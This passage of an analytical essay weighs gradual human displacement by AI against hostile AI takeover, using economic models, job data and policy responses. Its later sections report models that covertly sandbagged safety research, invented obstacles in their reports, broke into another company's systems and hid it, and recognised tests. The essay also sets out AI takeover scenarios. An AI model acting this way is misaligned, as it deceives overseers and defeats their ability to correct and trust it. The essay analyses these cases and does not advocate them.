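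A defender of Barnett could reply that AIs would want to protect property in general, because every model will eventually be obsolete and none should want a precedent for robbing the obsolete. Any member of a conspiracy might also do better by warning the humans. These are real obstacles, but AIs could agree to protect only one another's property, much as the Europeans respected one another's claims while ignoring everybody else's.

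This objection weakens Barnett's argument more than Salib and Goldstein's, because his relies partly on AIs opposing one another, while theirs already models all AIs as a single player.

They worry more that rights could make an eventual war worse. An AI might stay peaceful while it got rich, spend the money on becoming more capable, and attack once it could win with few losses. They would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. They would also deny AIs comprehensive privacy rights and any right to copy themselves freely.

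Salib and Goldstein still think giving AIs rights would reduce the danger overall, because in their model an AI of moderate power will almost certainly attack without them. Someone who thinks such an AI might not attack has less reason to risk making it rich.

### A peaceful loss of power

Barnett argues that AI could come to hold nearly everything without a war, and he thinks this could be a good outcome. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose most of their relative influence but keep their rights and may live better than before. Duvenaud used the English aristocracy as a warning about falling behind, but Barnett points out that many aristocrats invested in industry and did well, even as their class lost its dominance.

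He also makes a moral argument. People let children grow up, become powerful and pursue goals their parents don't share. If an AI has a mind as sophisticated as a human's, he doesn't think running on silicon is a good reason to refuse it the same freedom. He accepts that caution is sensible while people know so little about how AIs will behave.

On this view, the word "disempowerment" obscures the difference between receiving a small share of income and being badly off. In April 2024 Barnett complained that *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* defines the term too vaguely to identify a world in which humans receive less than 1% of income but have a high standard of living. Kulveit and his co-authors would call that relative disempowerment. Barnett's forecast of who will hold the wealth is close to their worst case, but he is much less worried about it.

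Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on Carlsmith's framework, thought a lawful transfer could still end in catastrophe. Once in charge, AIs might decide that humans used too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means, and then cull all but a small population kept in something like a nature reserve. Barnett's later definition of peaceful disempowerment excludes this outcome because humans would have lost their rights. But it could still follow a lawful transfer, and by then people would have little influence to prevent it.

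*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* criticises people with this outlook for treating succession by arbitrary AI agents as good. Barnett told Cotton-Barratt that he thinks people should try to shape the future for the better rather than just shrug. He conceded that a lawful future could be worthless, for instance if AIs built a great civilisation in which nobody was conscious, though he doesn't think this is likely. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the concern that people might not have accepted a lawful and peaceful change voluntarily.

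## Whether giving way to competition is voluntary

The distinction between displacement and takeover depends on people choosing to cede roles to AI in the first case and AI seizing them in the second. But the chief executive of Hammer Co. never wanted the robots, and nobody asked the staff whether they did. If people can cede a role unwillingly, displacement and takeover may be more alike than their definitions suggest.

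Calling a transfer of power "voluntary" could mean that it is lawful, that it is peaceful, that the people it affects consent to it, or that they could reverse it. A transfer can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. If a farmer falls behind on a loan and loses the farm at auction, the sale is lawful and peaceful, but the farmer didn't want it and may never be able to buy the land back.

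### Lawful ways to ruin everyone

Barnett's argument that a rich AI would rather trade than fight covers only violent or unlawful takeovers. In the 2024 discussion of Carlsmith's framework, he said he used those words because they describe what most people mean by a plot to take over the world. He conceded that he had no answer there for anyone worried about a lawful, peaceful takeover, in which people voluntarily hand control to AI over time.

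Kokotajlo replied that people should worry about that too, and gave two deliberately extreme cases. In one, AIs invent an ideology as contagious as communism and Christianity combined, and its followers willingly starve so that the robot economy can grow. In the other, AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution and then cover the ocean floor with self-replicating factories. The factories boil the oceans and kill everyone except the politicians, who get special protection. Kokotajlo added that "lawful and peaceful" doesn't mean "voluntary".

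Barnett answered that he would call the factories both violent and unlawful, unless bribery was legal and nobody tried to stop the AIs. On the ideology, he thought it very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in speculative futures, and he expected most realistic cases to be morally ambiguous. Kokotajlo then replaced the bribes in the scenario with legal lobbying. He pointed out that nobody calls coal companies violent, even though their pollution melts the ice caps and causes floods.

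Kokotajlo's argument about the factories is stronger than Barnett's. Barnett's test seems to count the factories as violent only if the victims fight back, and people who don't see the danger in time won't. The ideology is a harder case, because its followers do agree to starve. It is a takeover if the AIs deceived them, but displacement with a horrible result if the AIs persuaded them honestly.

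In another online discussion, someone described to Barnett a less dramatic scenario in which AIs legally buy up farmland and use it for something else, and over months or years large numbers of people become unable to provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad, whether AIs or humans did it, but he didn't expect it. He thought automation would create so much wealth that people could live on dividends, welfare, charity or help from relatives, or do jobs such as childcare for customers who prefer a human. The other person replied that it would be unwise to let more than 90% of people depend on welfare or charity, because they would have lost their bargaining power.

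Everyone who signs a contract in this case consents to it. The people who would have eaten the crops aren't parties to the sale, so nobody needs their agreement. Barnett's answer gives reasons to think they would still eat, but it doesn't address whether they consented.

### A result that nobody chose

Competition can also give the people who do make the choices a result that none of them wanted. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that each decide what fraction of their staff to replace with AI. A firm keeps everything it saves on wages. But the people it dismisses have less to spend, and the lost sales fall on every firm in the market. Within the range where firms automate some jobs but not all, each firm does best by automating the fraction

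*a* = (*s* − *d*/*N*)/*k*

Here *s* is the saving on each automated job, *d* is the spending the market loses with each one, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* measures how quickly jobs get harder to automate as a firm automates more of them. If the firms could act together, they would choose (*s* − *d*)/*k*, which is lower because together they bear all of *d*.

Suppose that ten firms pay $100 for each job, that AI does the same job for $30, and that each lost job costs the market $35 in sales. These proportions come from an illustration in the paper. Suppose also that the extra cost of automating a job rises from zero for the first job to *k* = $100 for the last. Each firm then replaces 66.5% of its staff, although all ten would make more money if they all stopped at 35%.

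| What the firms do | Change in profit, per original job |
|---|---|
| All automate 35% | +$6.13 |
| One automates 66.5% while the others stay at 35% | +$11.09 for that firm |
| All automate 66.5% | +$1.16 |
| One stays at 35% while the others automate 66.5% | −$3.80 for that firm |

Nobody threatens these firms, and their managers can all see where this leads. A promise to stop at 35% wouldn't hold, because each firm earns more by breaking it whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss that falls on the firm's rivals, would solve the problem. In this example the tax would be $31.50 per job. If the government paid the revenue back to the firms in fixed sums, they would all earn more than they do without the tax, so they would have good reason to vote for it even while dismissing two-thirds of their staff. Their decision to automate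 is therefore poor evidence that they consent to the result.

The gap exists only if dismissed workers stay poorer. If they soon found equally good jobs, *d* would be zero and the firms would lose nothing by competing. The model covers profits and wages but not political influence, so it supports only the claim that firms may automate more than they would like.

Displacement happens because people and institutions choose AI, but those who choose it aren't necessarily the ones who lose influence. In the model, the owners have some choice and the workers have none. In a real firm, an owner may welcome robots that the staff would have voted against.

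People who run AI companies say they are in a similar position to Hammer Co. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. His remark appears in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from the office of US senator Bernie Sanders. An executive who doesn't want to slow down also has a reason to say this, so such offers are hard to test until someone accepts one.

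In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI able to do whole jobs is inevitable because it will be so useful, and that a company can only hasten it or wait for somebody else to build it. This is compatible with Barnett's view that AI could gain power through voluntary trade, because people can trade freely without choosing the overall outcome. For example, shoppers freely buy bread at a price that none of them chose. If automation works the same way, it is misleading to say that humanity decided to hand over its work.

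It isn't obvious who could decide on humanity's behalf whether to give way to competition. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity, unlike a company or an army, has no central authority and no explicit goals. On their account, it can lose control as many local decisions to delegate add up, even if most of them are rational. Governments and treaties can supply some of the missing authority, which is why the premise that no collective action stops displacement matters so much.

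### Surrender without a fight

A transfer of power can also look peaceful when rulers give way because others before them were overthrown. The commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* who disputed the comparison with kings made this point about the later British monarchs.

Those last transfers were lawful and bloodless, and the kings agreed to them. The same could be true of governments that signed control over to AI after watching AI overthrow their neighbours. This would still be takeover, even if the signing alone looked like ceding power, because takeover includes seizing control in ways that forestall resistance, and fear of an AI attack would have kept these governments from resisting.

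Hammer Co. acts under a threat too, since it will go bankrupt if it keeps its staff. But its rival isn't trying to make it do anything. The rival would buy robots and cut prices whether or not Hammer Co. followed, whereas a conqueror makes threats to get a surrender. So competition can leave people with no acceptable alternative without anyone having coerced them. The case therefore still counts as displacement rather than takeover, though the distinction may matter little to the staff.

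The same commenter thought that fear wasn't the only reason kings and aristocrats gave way, and that some were sincerely persuaded by the writers they read, who were mostly commoners. The court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because nobody on its side was as witty. AI might make witty writing easy to produce. Even if people who favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-written material and their opponents paid for the rest, the commenter thought both sides might be about equally engaging, so readers could choose the side they preferred. Giving way after being persuaded like this would be much closer to consent than surrender would be, provided the arguments were honest and readers saw both sides.

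### No clear moment of loss

People can't object to a loss they haven't noticed. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make such a loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their main concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-person town council that decides by majority, any three councillors form a minimal decisive coalition.

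Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce human agency, and the council can illustrate each of them:

- **Human disenfranchisement** means that fewer people take part in decisions. If software does the work of two councillors and the town abolishes their seats, two people can now settle everything. (This is much narrower than what Bales calls "disenfranchisement".)
- **AI enfranchisement** means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. Suppose the town adds AI councillors one at a time. Five humans can still outvote four AIs. Once there is a fifth AI, neither side can win alone, and a sixth lets the AIs decide without any human vote.
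- **AI agenda control** means that AI influences which options people get to consider. All five humans keep their votes, but an AI picks the two building plans they see out of the ten that architects submitted.

Agenda control is the hardest to notice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded. The councillors in the example would consent to every decision they made, and by a count of votes, humans would be in full control.

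Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the final stage of a loss of agency, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That description also fits a human dictator, so it matters whether the members are people or AIs. The mathematics describes what a loss of agency would look like, but it can't show that any real council is heading for one.

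Boudreaux expects people to lose control gradually, not in one dramatic moment. Each decision to delegate may make sense and even come as a relief, but after thousands or millions of them, no human is really deciding anything. He suggests watching for trends, such as how often people override an AI's recommendations and how much time they have to consider each one.

He also gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover their agency. AIs in control would have to choose to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from all the institutions that had come to use it would be costly and complicated. Only the first reason involves an AI refusing to give up control. The other two could make displacement permanent even if every system was obedient, so Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations keep the experts they would need to restore human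 decision-making and check whether they could still do it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people can lose the ability to reverse course while they remain alive and prosperous, so a population's comfort doesn't prove that it still has that ability. But any such loss should be measured against the control people have now, which is far from complete. One online commenter on gradual disempowerment observed that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off, because the law protects its owner too.

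### Whether people would let it happen

Davidson thinks the slow pace of displacement would help people stop it. An AI takeover or a coup may not be visible until it is too late to respond, whereas gradual problems give people time to study them, with help from AI. Everyone would also have a strong reason to act if they were all about to lose everything. This argument works well for losses people can see, such as layoffs, but less well for the kind of loss Boudreaux describes.

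In his August 2026 critique, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out serious opposition, and he cites past resistance by workers. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–1812, and rioters smashed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, and so may be better able to organise.

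Jedlička imagines two hostile blocs. "AI-loyalists" would include AI companies, their staff and everyone else whose living depended on the technology, while their opponents would be people who had lost jobs or independence to it. The conflict might begin before very capable AI exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to AI's *expected* arrival become strong enough to redirect its development.

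Jedlička's historical examples make a persuasive case that some people would resist, but they do not show that resistance succeeds. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt AI, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. He also notes that Kulveit and his co-authors mention revolt but assume that AI-enhanced security forces would hold it off. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether resistance would work.

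In 2026 some of the resistance came from inside the AI companies. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

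Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories wanted the option of a pause rather than an immediate pause. Even so, the letter is some evidence for Davidson's view that the few people in charge of AI would try to coordinate if they saw trouble coming. State lawmakers applied outside pressure in September with a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026) urging the leading labs to pace development together.

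There are also signs of the bloc that Jedlička expects on the other side. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Anyone whose pension holds those shares could lose money if AI development slows, even if they dislike the technology or fear for their own job.

Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar went much further than the letter. In September they announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill had not become law by early December. When it was announced, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for it as unclear, but noted that Sanders and the right-wing strategist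 Steve Bannon had already found common ground in opposing data centres.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would restrain both economic displacement and hostile takeover because it defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what displacement requires. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the government. The ban could therefore apply to a system that can do most people's jobs, even if it has no ability to seize power.

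But the politicians justified the bill mainly by the danger of losing control of AI. The press release announcing it, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites AI agents that escaped their restrictions and hacked into other companies, and doesn't mention unemployment. The Hugging Face incident also came shortly before "Pacing the Frontier". This partly supports Jedlička, because people did react before AI had done most of the damage they feared. Their reaction is weaker evidence that they would respond to displacement, which might never produce an incident as frightening as a break-in.

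Some opponents of superintelligence ask for public consent as well as safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* quotes a statement, signed by more than 50,000 people, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore remain without public support, even if everyone agreed that superintelligence was safe.

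### Who blocks the way back

If people decide after years of economic displacement to take back the power grid, the ministries or the army, what happens next can turn that displacement into a hostile takeover.

| What stops people from taking a role back | Outcome |
|---|---|
| They have lost the skills, or can't bear the cost | Displacement, perhaps permanent |
| Owners, officials or voters who benefit from AI | Displacement, enforced by other humans |
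| Police robots that obey those owners or officials | Displacement, enforced by other humans |
| AI systems that use force or deception to keep control | Takeover |

Soldiers put down the Luddites to defend the factory owners' property, and the machines played no part in the suppression. If a future government used robots for the same job, the people on the street might see no difference between that and a takeover. But humans would still be in charge, and the remedy would be to change the government or its orders. That remedy would fail if the robots ignored an order to stand down.

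Cases where AI advisers persuade a minister to leave AI in charge of the grid are harder to classify. If the advisers lie about the risks of taking back control, AI is keeping control by deception, even though a human signs the decision. If they assess the risks honestly and the minister agrees, a human has decided against taking back control. An outsider might not be able to tell which happened, especially if the AI also chose the options in the minister's briefing.

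An AI that legally owned the grid could also go to court to keep it, and win. It would have prevented the reversal lawfully, with a human judge's agreement. Whether this is a takeover depends on what people could do next. People would still be in control if parliament could change the law and the AI would comply. If the AI would defy the new law, the takeover would happen once parliament passed it.

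These cases require different proof. Someone who argues that displacement would be permanent has to show only that people would fail to reverse it, for any reason. Lost skills or stubborn owners might be enough. Someone who argues that it would end in takeover has to show that AI systems would stop people from reversing it.

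## What present evidence shows about each outcome

Nobody has yet tried to take back control of a power grid or an army from AI, so there is no direct evidence of how that would go. There is evidence about several of the earlier premises, but most of it bears on only one of the two outcomes.

### How much paid work AI can do

Displacement requires AI that does most valuable work better or more cheaply than people. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported 41.3% for the new model, 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

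An AI agent can be worth using even if it sometimes fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $10, and checking the result costs $100 of someone's time. A client who always tries the AI first, and pays the freelancer when it fails, spends an average of $695 per project if the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time and about $462 if it succeeds 41.3% of the time. At these invented prices, trying the AI first saves money if it succeeds more than about 18% of the time, a rate the best models have only recently passed. At the 41.3% success rate, freelancers would still get about 59% of the projects.

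The index covers work that people can do remotely on a computer. For physical work, Anthropic reports a score of 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. That is fast progress, but success in a simulation is weak evidence that robots could run a mine or a chip factory. An AI would need robots that could do such work before it could do without people.

AI is also widely used. In surveys, close to half of American workers say they use it. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. But people can use AI without ceding a role to it, as when an accountant asks a chatbot to check a formula but still does the accounts.

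### Young workers' jobs

If employers were replacing people with AI, the effect might appear first among people seeking their first jobs. Researchers in three countries have looked for it there.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same group of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

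Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10% in the three least exposed. The more exposed group now has about 19% fewer workers than it would have if it had kept pace, or 89 rather than 110 for every 100 it had in 2022. Older workers show no comparable gap.

*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) examines new permanent contracts in France, using a language model to rate the exposure of more than 1,500 occupations (Alliancy, *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*). Among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires fell much further in the most exposed occupations. Fewer young people also left those jobs, so the fall in hiring didn't produce an equal fall in employment. About 600 of the 6,000 firms in the study said they used AI intensively. Hiring of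 young people had been weaker at these firms than at the others, but total employment wasn't significantly different.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, youth hiring had fallen more in jobs with little exposure to AI.

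| Country and measure | Change in more exposed jobs | Change in less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France: new permanent hires, ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −8% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29, six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | from 3.2% to 3.0% | from 4.0% to 3.3% |

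The rows measure different things, so the sizes aren't comparable, but the Canadian result is still in the opposite direction. The Bank of Canada found something closer to the American pattern. It reports that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while people in both groups have left their jobs at about the same rate. But it also reports that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations began rising in 2019, which is too early for ChatGPT to have started the rise.

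None of these studies shows that AI caused the changes. The best reason to suspect that it did is that the American declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The French researchers didn't measure how heavily firms used AI until early 2026, long after the differences in hiring had appeared. The studies are modest evidence that AI has begun to reduce hiring for some junior jobs, and good evidence that it hadn't caused mass unemployment by mid-2026.

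Even if AI caused the whole American gap, that would support only the premises that AI can do the work and that employers choose to use it. None of these studies measures political influence or ownership. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job can still vote, and the salary a firm saves still goes to its human owners or customers. To test whether people's influence depends on their work, researchers would have to check whether governments pay less attention to groups whose work they no longer need.

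In all the data that show an effect, firms hire fewer people rather than dismissing more. If displacement continues this way, it may provoke less of the political resistance that Jedlička expects than mass layoffs would, because people can't strike to keep jobs they never got, and they may never learn that AI was the reason they were not hired.

### Handing decisions to chatbots

People can also cede decisions outside work. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. They couldn't follow people after the conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.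 A Claude model rated each conversation, and the researchers checked the method against human ratings.

About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, which would be roughly 1,150 conversations in the sample. The rate of severe potential was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. In a typical case involving actions, someone asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner or relative and sent its message word for word. Some of these users later wrote that they regretted it.

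Anthropic's summary of the research describes people "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude going along instead of redirecting them. Users gave these conversations more approval than average, although approval fell below average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. Developers use people's ratings to train models, so a company that trained on approval in the moment could unintentionally encourage people to hand over more decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether people's behaviour changed or just the mix of people giving feedback.

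This is good evidence that some people willingly cede personal decisions to AI. It doesn't measure gradual disempowerment, because "disempowerment" has a different meaning here. Someone who believes a chatbot's conspiracy theory is situationally disempowered even if they still have a job, a vote and a large fortune, while a worker who loses a job to AI and understands what happened is not. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Mitchell, by contrast, worries about what happens when people who have lost a skill suddenly need it.

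Sharma and colleagues make the distinction themselves and suggest a way to connect the two. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the teams' work reflects human values less faithfully, so will a growing share of the economy and culture. This argument needs evidence that such teams express people's values less faithfully, and romantic messages written by Claude fall far short of showing that.

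### Models that act against instructions

The evidence most relevant to takeover comes from cases where models acted against their instructions or their developers' interests. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had taken "covert actions" in tests, deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. OpenAI also said it had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways.

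In 2026 developers saw similar problems outside tests designed to find them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that took unwanted actions during limited use by staff. The company's earlier tests hadn't caught these failures. OpenAI suspended access, added tests and monitoring, and then let staff use the model again with restrictions. In the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide what they had done, and that Anthropic had similar incidents.

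In November OpenAI reported that its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety research without telling them. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the company's account, in which the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. To test this, researchers gave Astra coding tasks with the same technical content, described either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

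*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives more detail about the likely reason. The gap fell from 6 percentage points to 5 when the researchers excluded cases where Astra openly refused, and to 4.7 when they also excluded cases where its written reasoning showed that it intended to hold back secretly. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded every case in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. The simplest explanation is that Astra thought some of the work looked dangerous and did less of it instead of refusing. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities in order to influence its own deployment, or obstructing safety research as part of a plan, though it couldn't rule out motives that the reasoning didn't reveal.

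In everyday use, Astra's reasoning rarely showed an explicit decision to help less without saying so. Such decisions appeared in 0.25% of tasks when OpenAI's staff asked for help with safety research, compared with 0.11% for ordinary capabilities research. Astra probably held back more often than this, because its reasoning usually contained no such decision even when the work suffered.

OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes findings that the GPT-6.2 models more often left known obstacles out of their reports, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Good results are less reassuring if a model can recognise tests, because it may behave differently outside them.

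### How this differs from a bid for control

A system that sought control would try to gain something that outlasted its task, such as money, access or copies of itself, and to keep it when people objected. Astra gained nothing of that kind by doing less work. One researcher whose project had stalled for days switched to another model and made quick progress. An AI that wanted to control OpenAI's safety research would have had a reason to prevent the switch, or at least to work well enough to keep the job.

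These findings support two of the premises for takeover, that models sometimes act on aims their developers didn't intend and that safeguards sometimes miss it. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to flag Astra's behaviour as misaligned. But the findings provide little support for the premise that seizing power would serve a model's aims better than lawful means, and none for the premise that a model could overcome a society's resistance.

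This evidence can greatly raise the probability that a model seeks influence and still leave a harmless explanation much more likely. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that training has produced a model that seeks influence. They expect such a model to hold back secretly on safety research 90% of the time, and a harmless but overcautious model to do so 10% of the time. Learning that the model does hold back should raise their estimate to about 8%. If the model then behaves well in a test it recognises as a test, the estimate should hardly change, because both kinds of model would pass.

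The same findings may count slightly against rapid displacement. An employer has less reason to replace staff with a system that abandons working solutions and invents obstacles, though a competitor may buy it anyway if it is cheap enough and the failures are rare. Combining all the alarming news about AI into a single level of risk hides the fact that some of it makes one outcome more likely and the other less likely.

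### Forecasts that combine the outcomes

A much-cited survey question about AI risk doesn't separate displacement from takeover. AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% both times. The mean in 2023 was about 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

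The survey question doesn't specify whether AI seizes control or people cede it, and it would also cover a war that people fought using AI. A researcher who expects robots to kill everyone could answer 10%, and so could one who expects people to live comfortably with no say in anything. So the result doesn't measure how many researchers fear a takeover. The answers also predate the rapid progress of the past three years.

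The question's wording also affected the answers. Another version asked about the same outcome, but only if it came from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways combined. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Mentioning loss of control may have brought a particular story to mind and made it seem more likely. Because the median changed so much with the wording, the exact figure doesn't deserve much weight.

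A better survey would ask separately about three outcomes: AI systems seizing control by force or deception, humanity losing its influence without such a seizure, and a small group of people keeping control while everyone else loses it. It would also ask separately about extinction, which could follow from any of the three.

One commenter in an online discussion of gradual disempowerment estimated a roughly 40% chance of either gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power with a loss of democracy. He put about 20% on AI that schemes against people, but only about 10% on a direct takeover, because he expected precautions to prevent some takeover attempts. He worried about the gradual route mainly because people can know about a danger and still not stop, as with climate change or the companies racing to build AI.

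The 40% for displacement includes worlds in which a few humans remain in charge, so displacement may not be four times as likely as takeover, as the comparison suggests. Davidson thinks that an extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as total human disempowerment with alignment solved. If that ratio applied here, about 36 of the 40 percentage points would go to concentration of power and fewer than 4 to a complete loss of human influence, which would make the complete loss less likely than a takeover. The two men may not be imagining the same futures, so the calculation isn't a forecast, but it shows that the ranking can reverse depending on whether rule by a few people counts as displacement. Some of those people might have used AI to stage a coup, which isn't economic displacement.

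### Observations that would tell the outcomes apart

Better evidence would come from watching what happens to the roles AI already has. CBS News notes that a first step would be to track how much work people are ceding to AI and which jobs it can do. That would measure the progress of displacement, but telling it apart from takeover would also require watching who benefits and what happens when people disagree with the AI.

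| What to observe | If people are only ceding roles | If AI is seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets AI's earnings | Human owners, or AI under laws that people can change | AI systems that hide money or assets from their owners |
| What happens when people overrule AI | It complies, even if people rarely overrule it | It misleads them, delays or works around the decision |
| What happens when people take back a role | The work may suffer because people have lost the skills | The system tries to keep the role or its access |

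Ownership is the easiest of these to define, but legal records could be misleading if people no longer control what they own on paper. It would help to ask when an owner last changed an AI-run company's plans against the AI's advice, and whether the change took effect. If a few owners can do this and nobody else has any influence, the problem is that power is concentrated among a few humans.

RAND's Boudreaux suggests tracking, among other trends, how often people overrule AI, but a low rate doesn't show whether they are catching its mistakes. Suppose an AI approves 1,000 loans a month, 20 of them wrongly, and staff reverse 20 decisions. They may have caught every mistake, or reversed 20 good decisions and missed all the bad ones. The bank could check by adding a few applications with known problems to the queue. If staff stop catching the errors, they have lost real control even though they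 still sign the forms. If the AI also hides evidence that would reveal its errors, the bank has a different and more urgent problem.

Taking a role back from an AI is the most informative test, because it can reveal both dependence and resistance. This already happens on a small scale. OpenAI suspended its long-running model after the unwanted actions, and Bensinger reports that it paused some model development in August. It has also told members of Congress that it is developing automated shutdown capabilities. These cases show that a developer can still withdraw a model from its own staff. They are much weaker evidence about a hospital or tax office that has relied on AI for ten years and no longer employs anyone who remembers the old system.

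Those institutions could practise while failures would do little harm. A tax office could take its AI offline for a week each year and have people process the returns. If the returns piled up, it would know it needed to train more staff. If it found that the AI had kept access it was supposed to give up, more staff wouldn't solve the problem.
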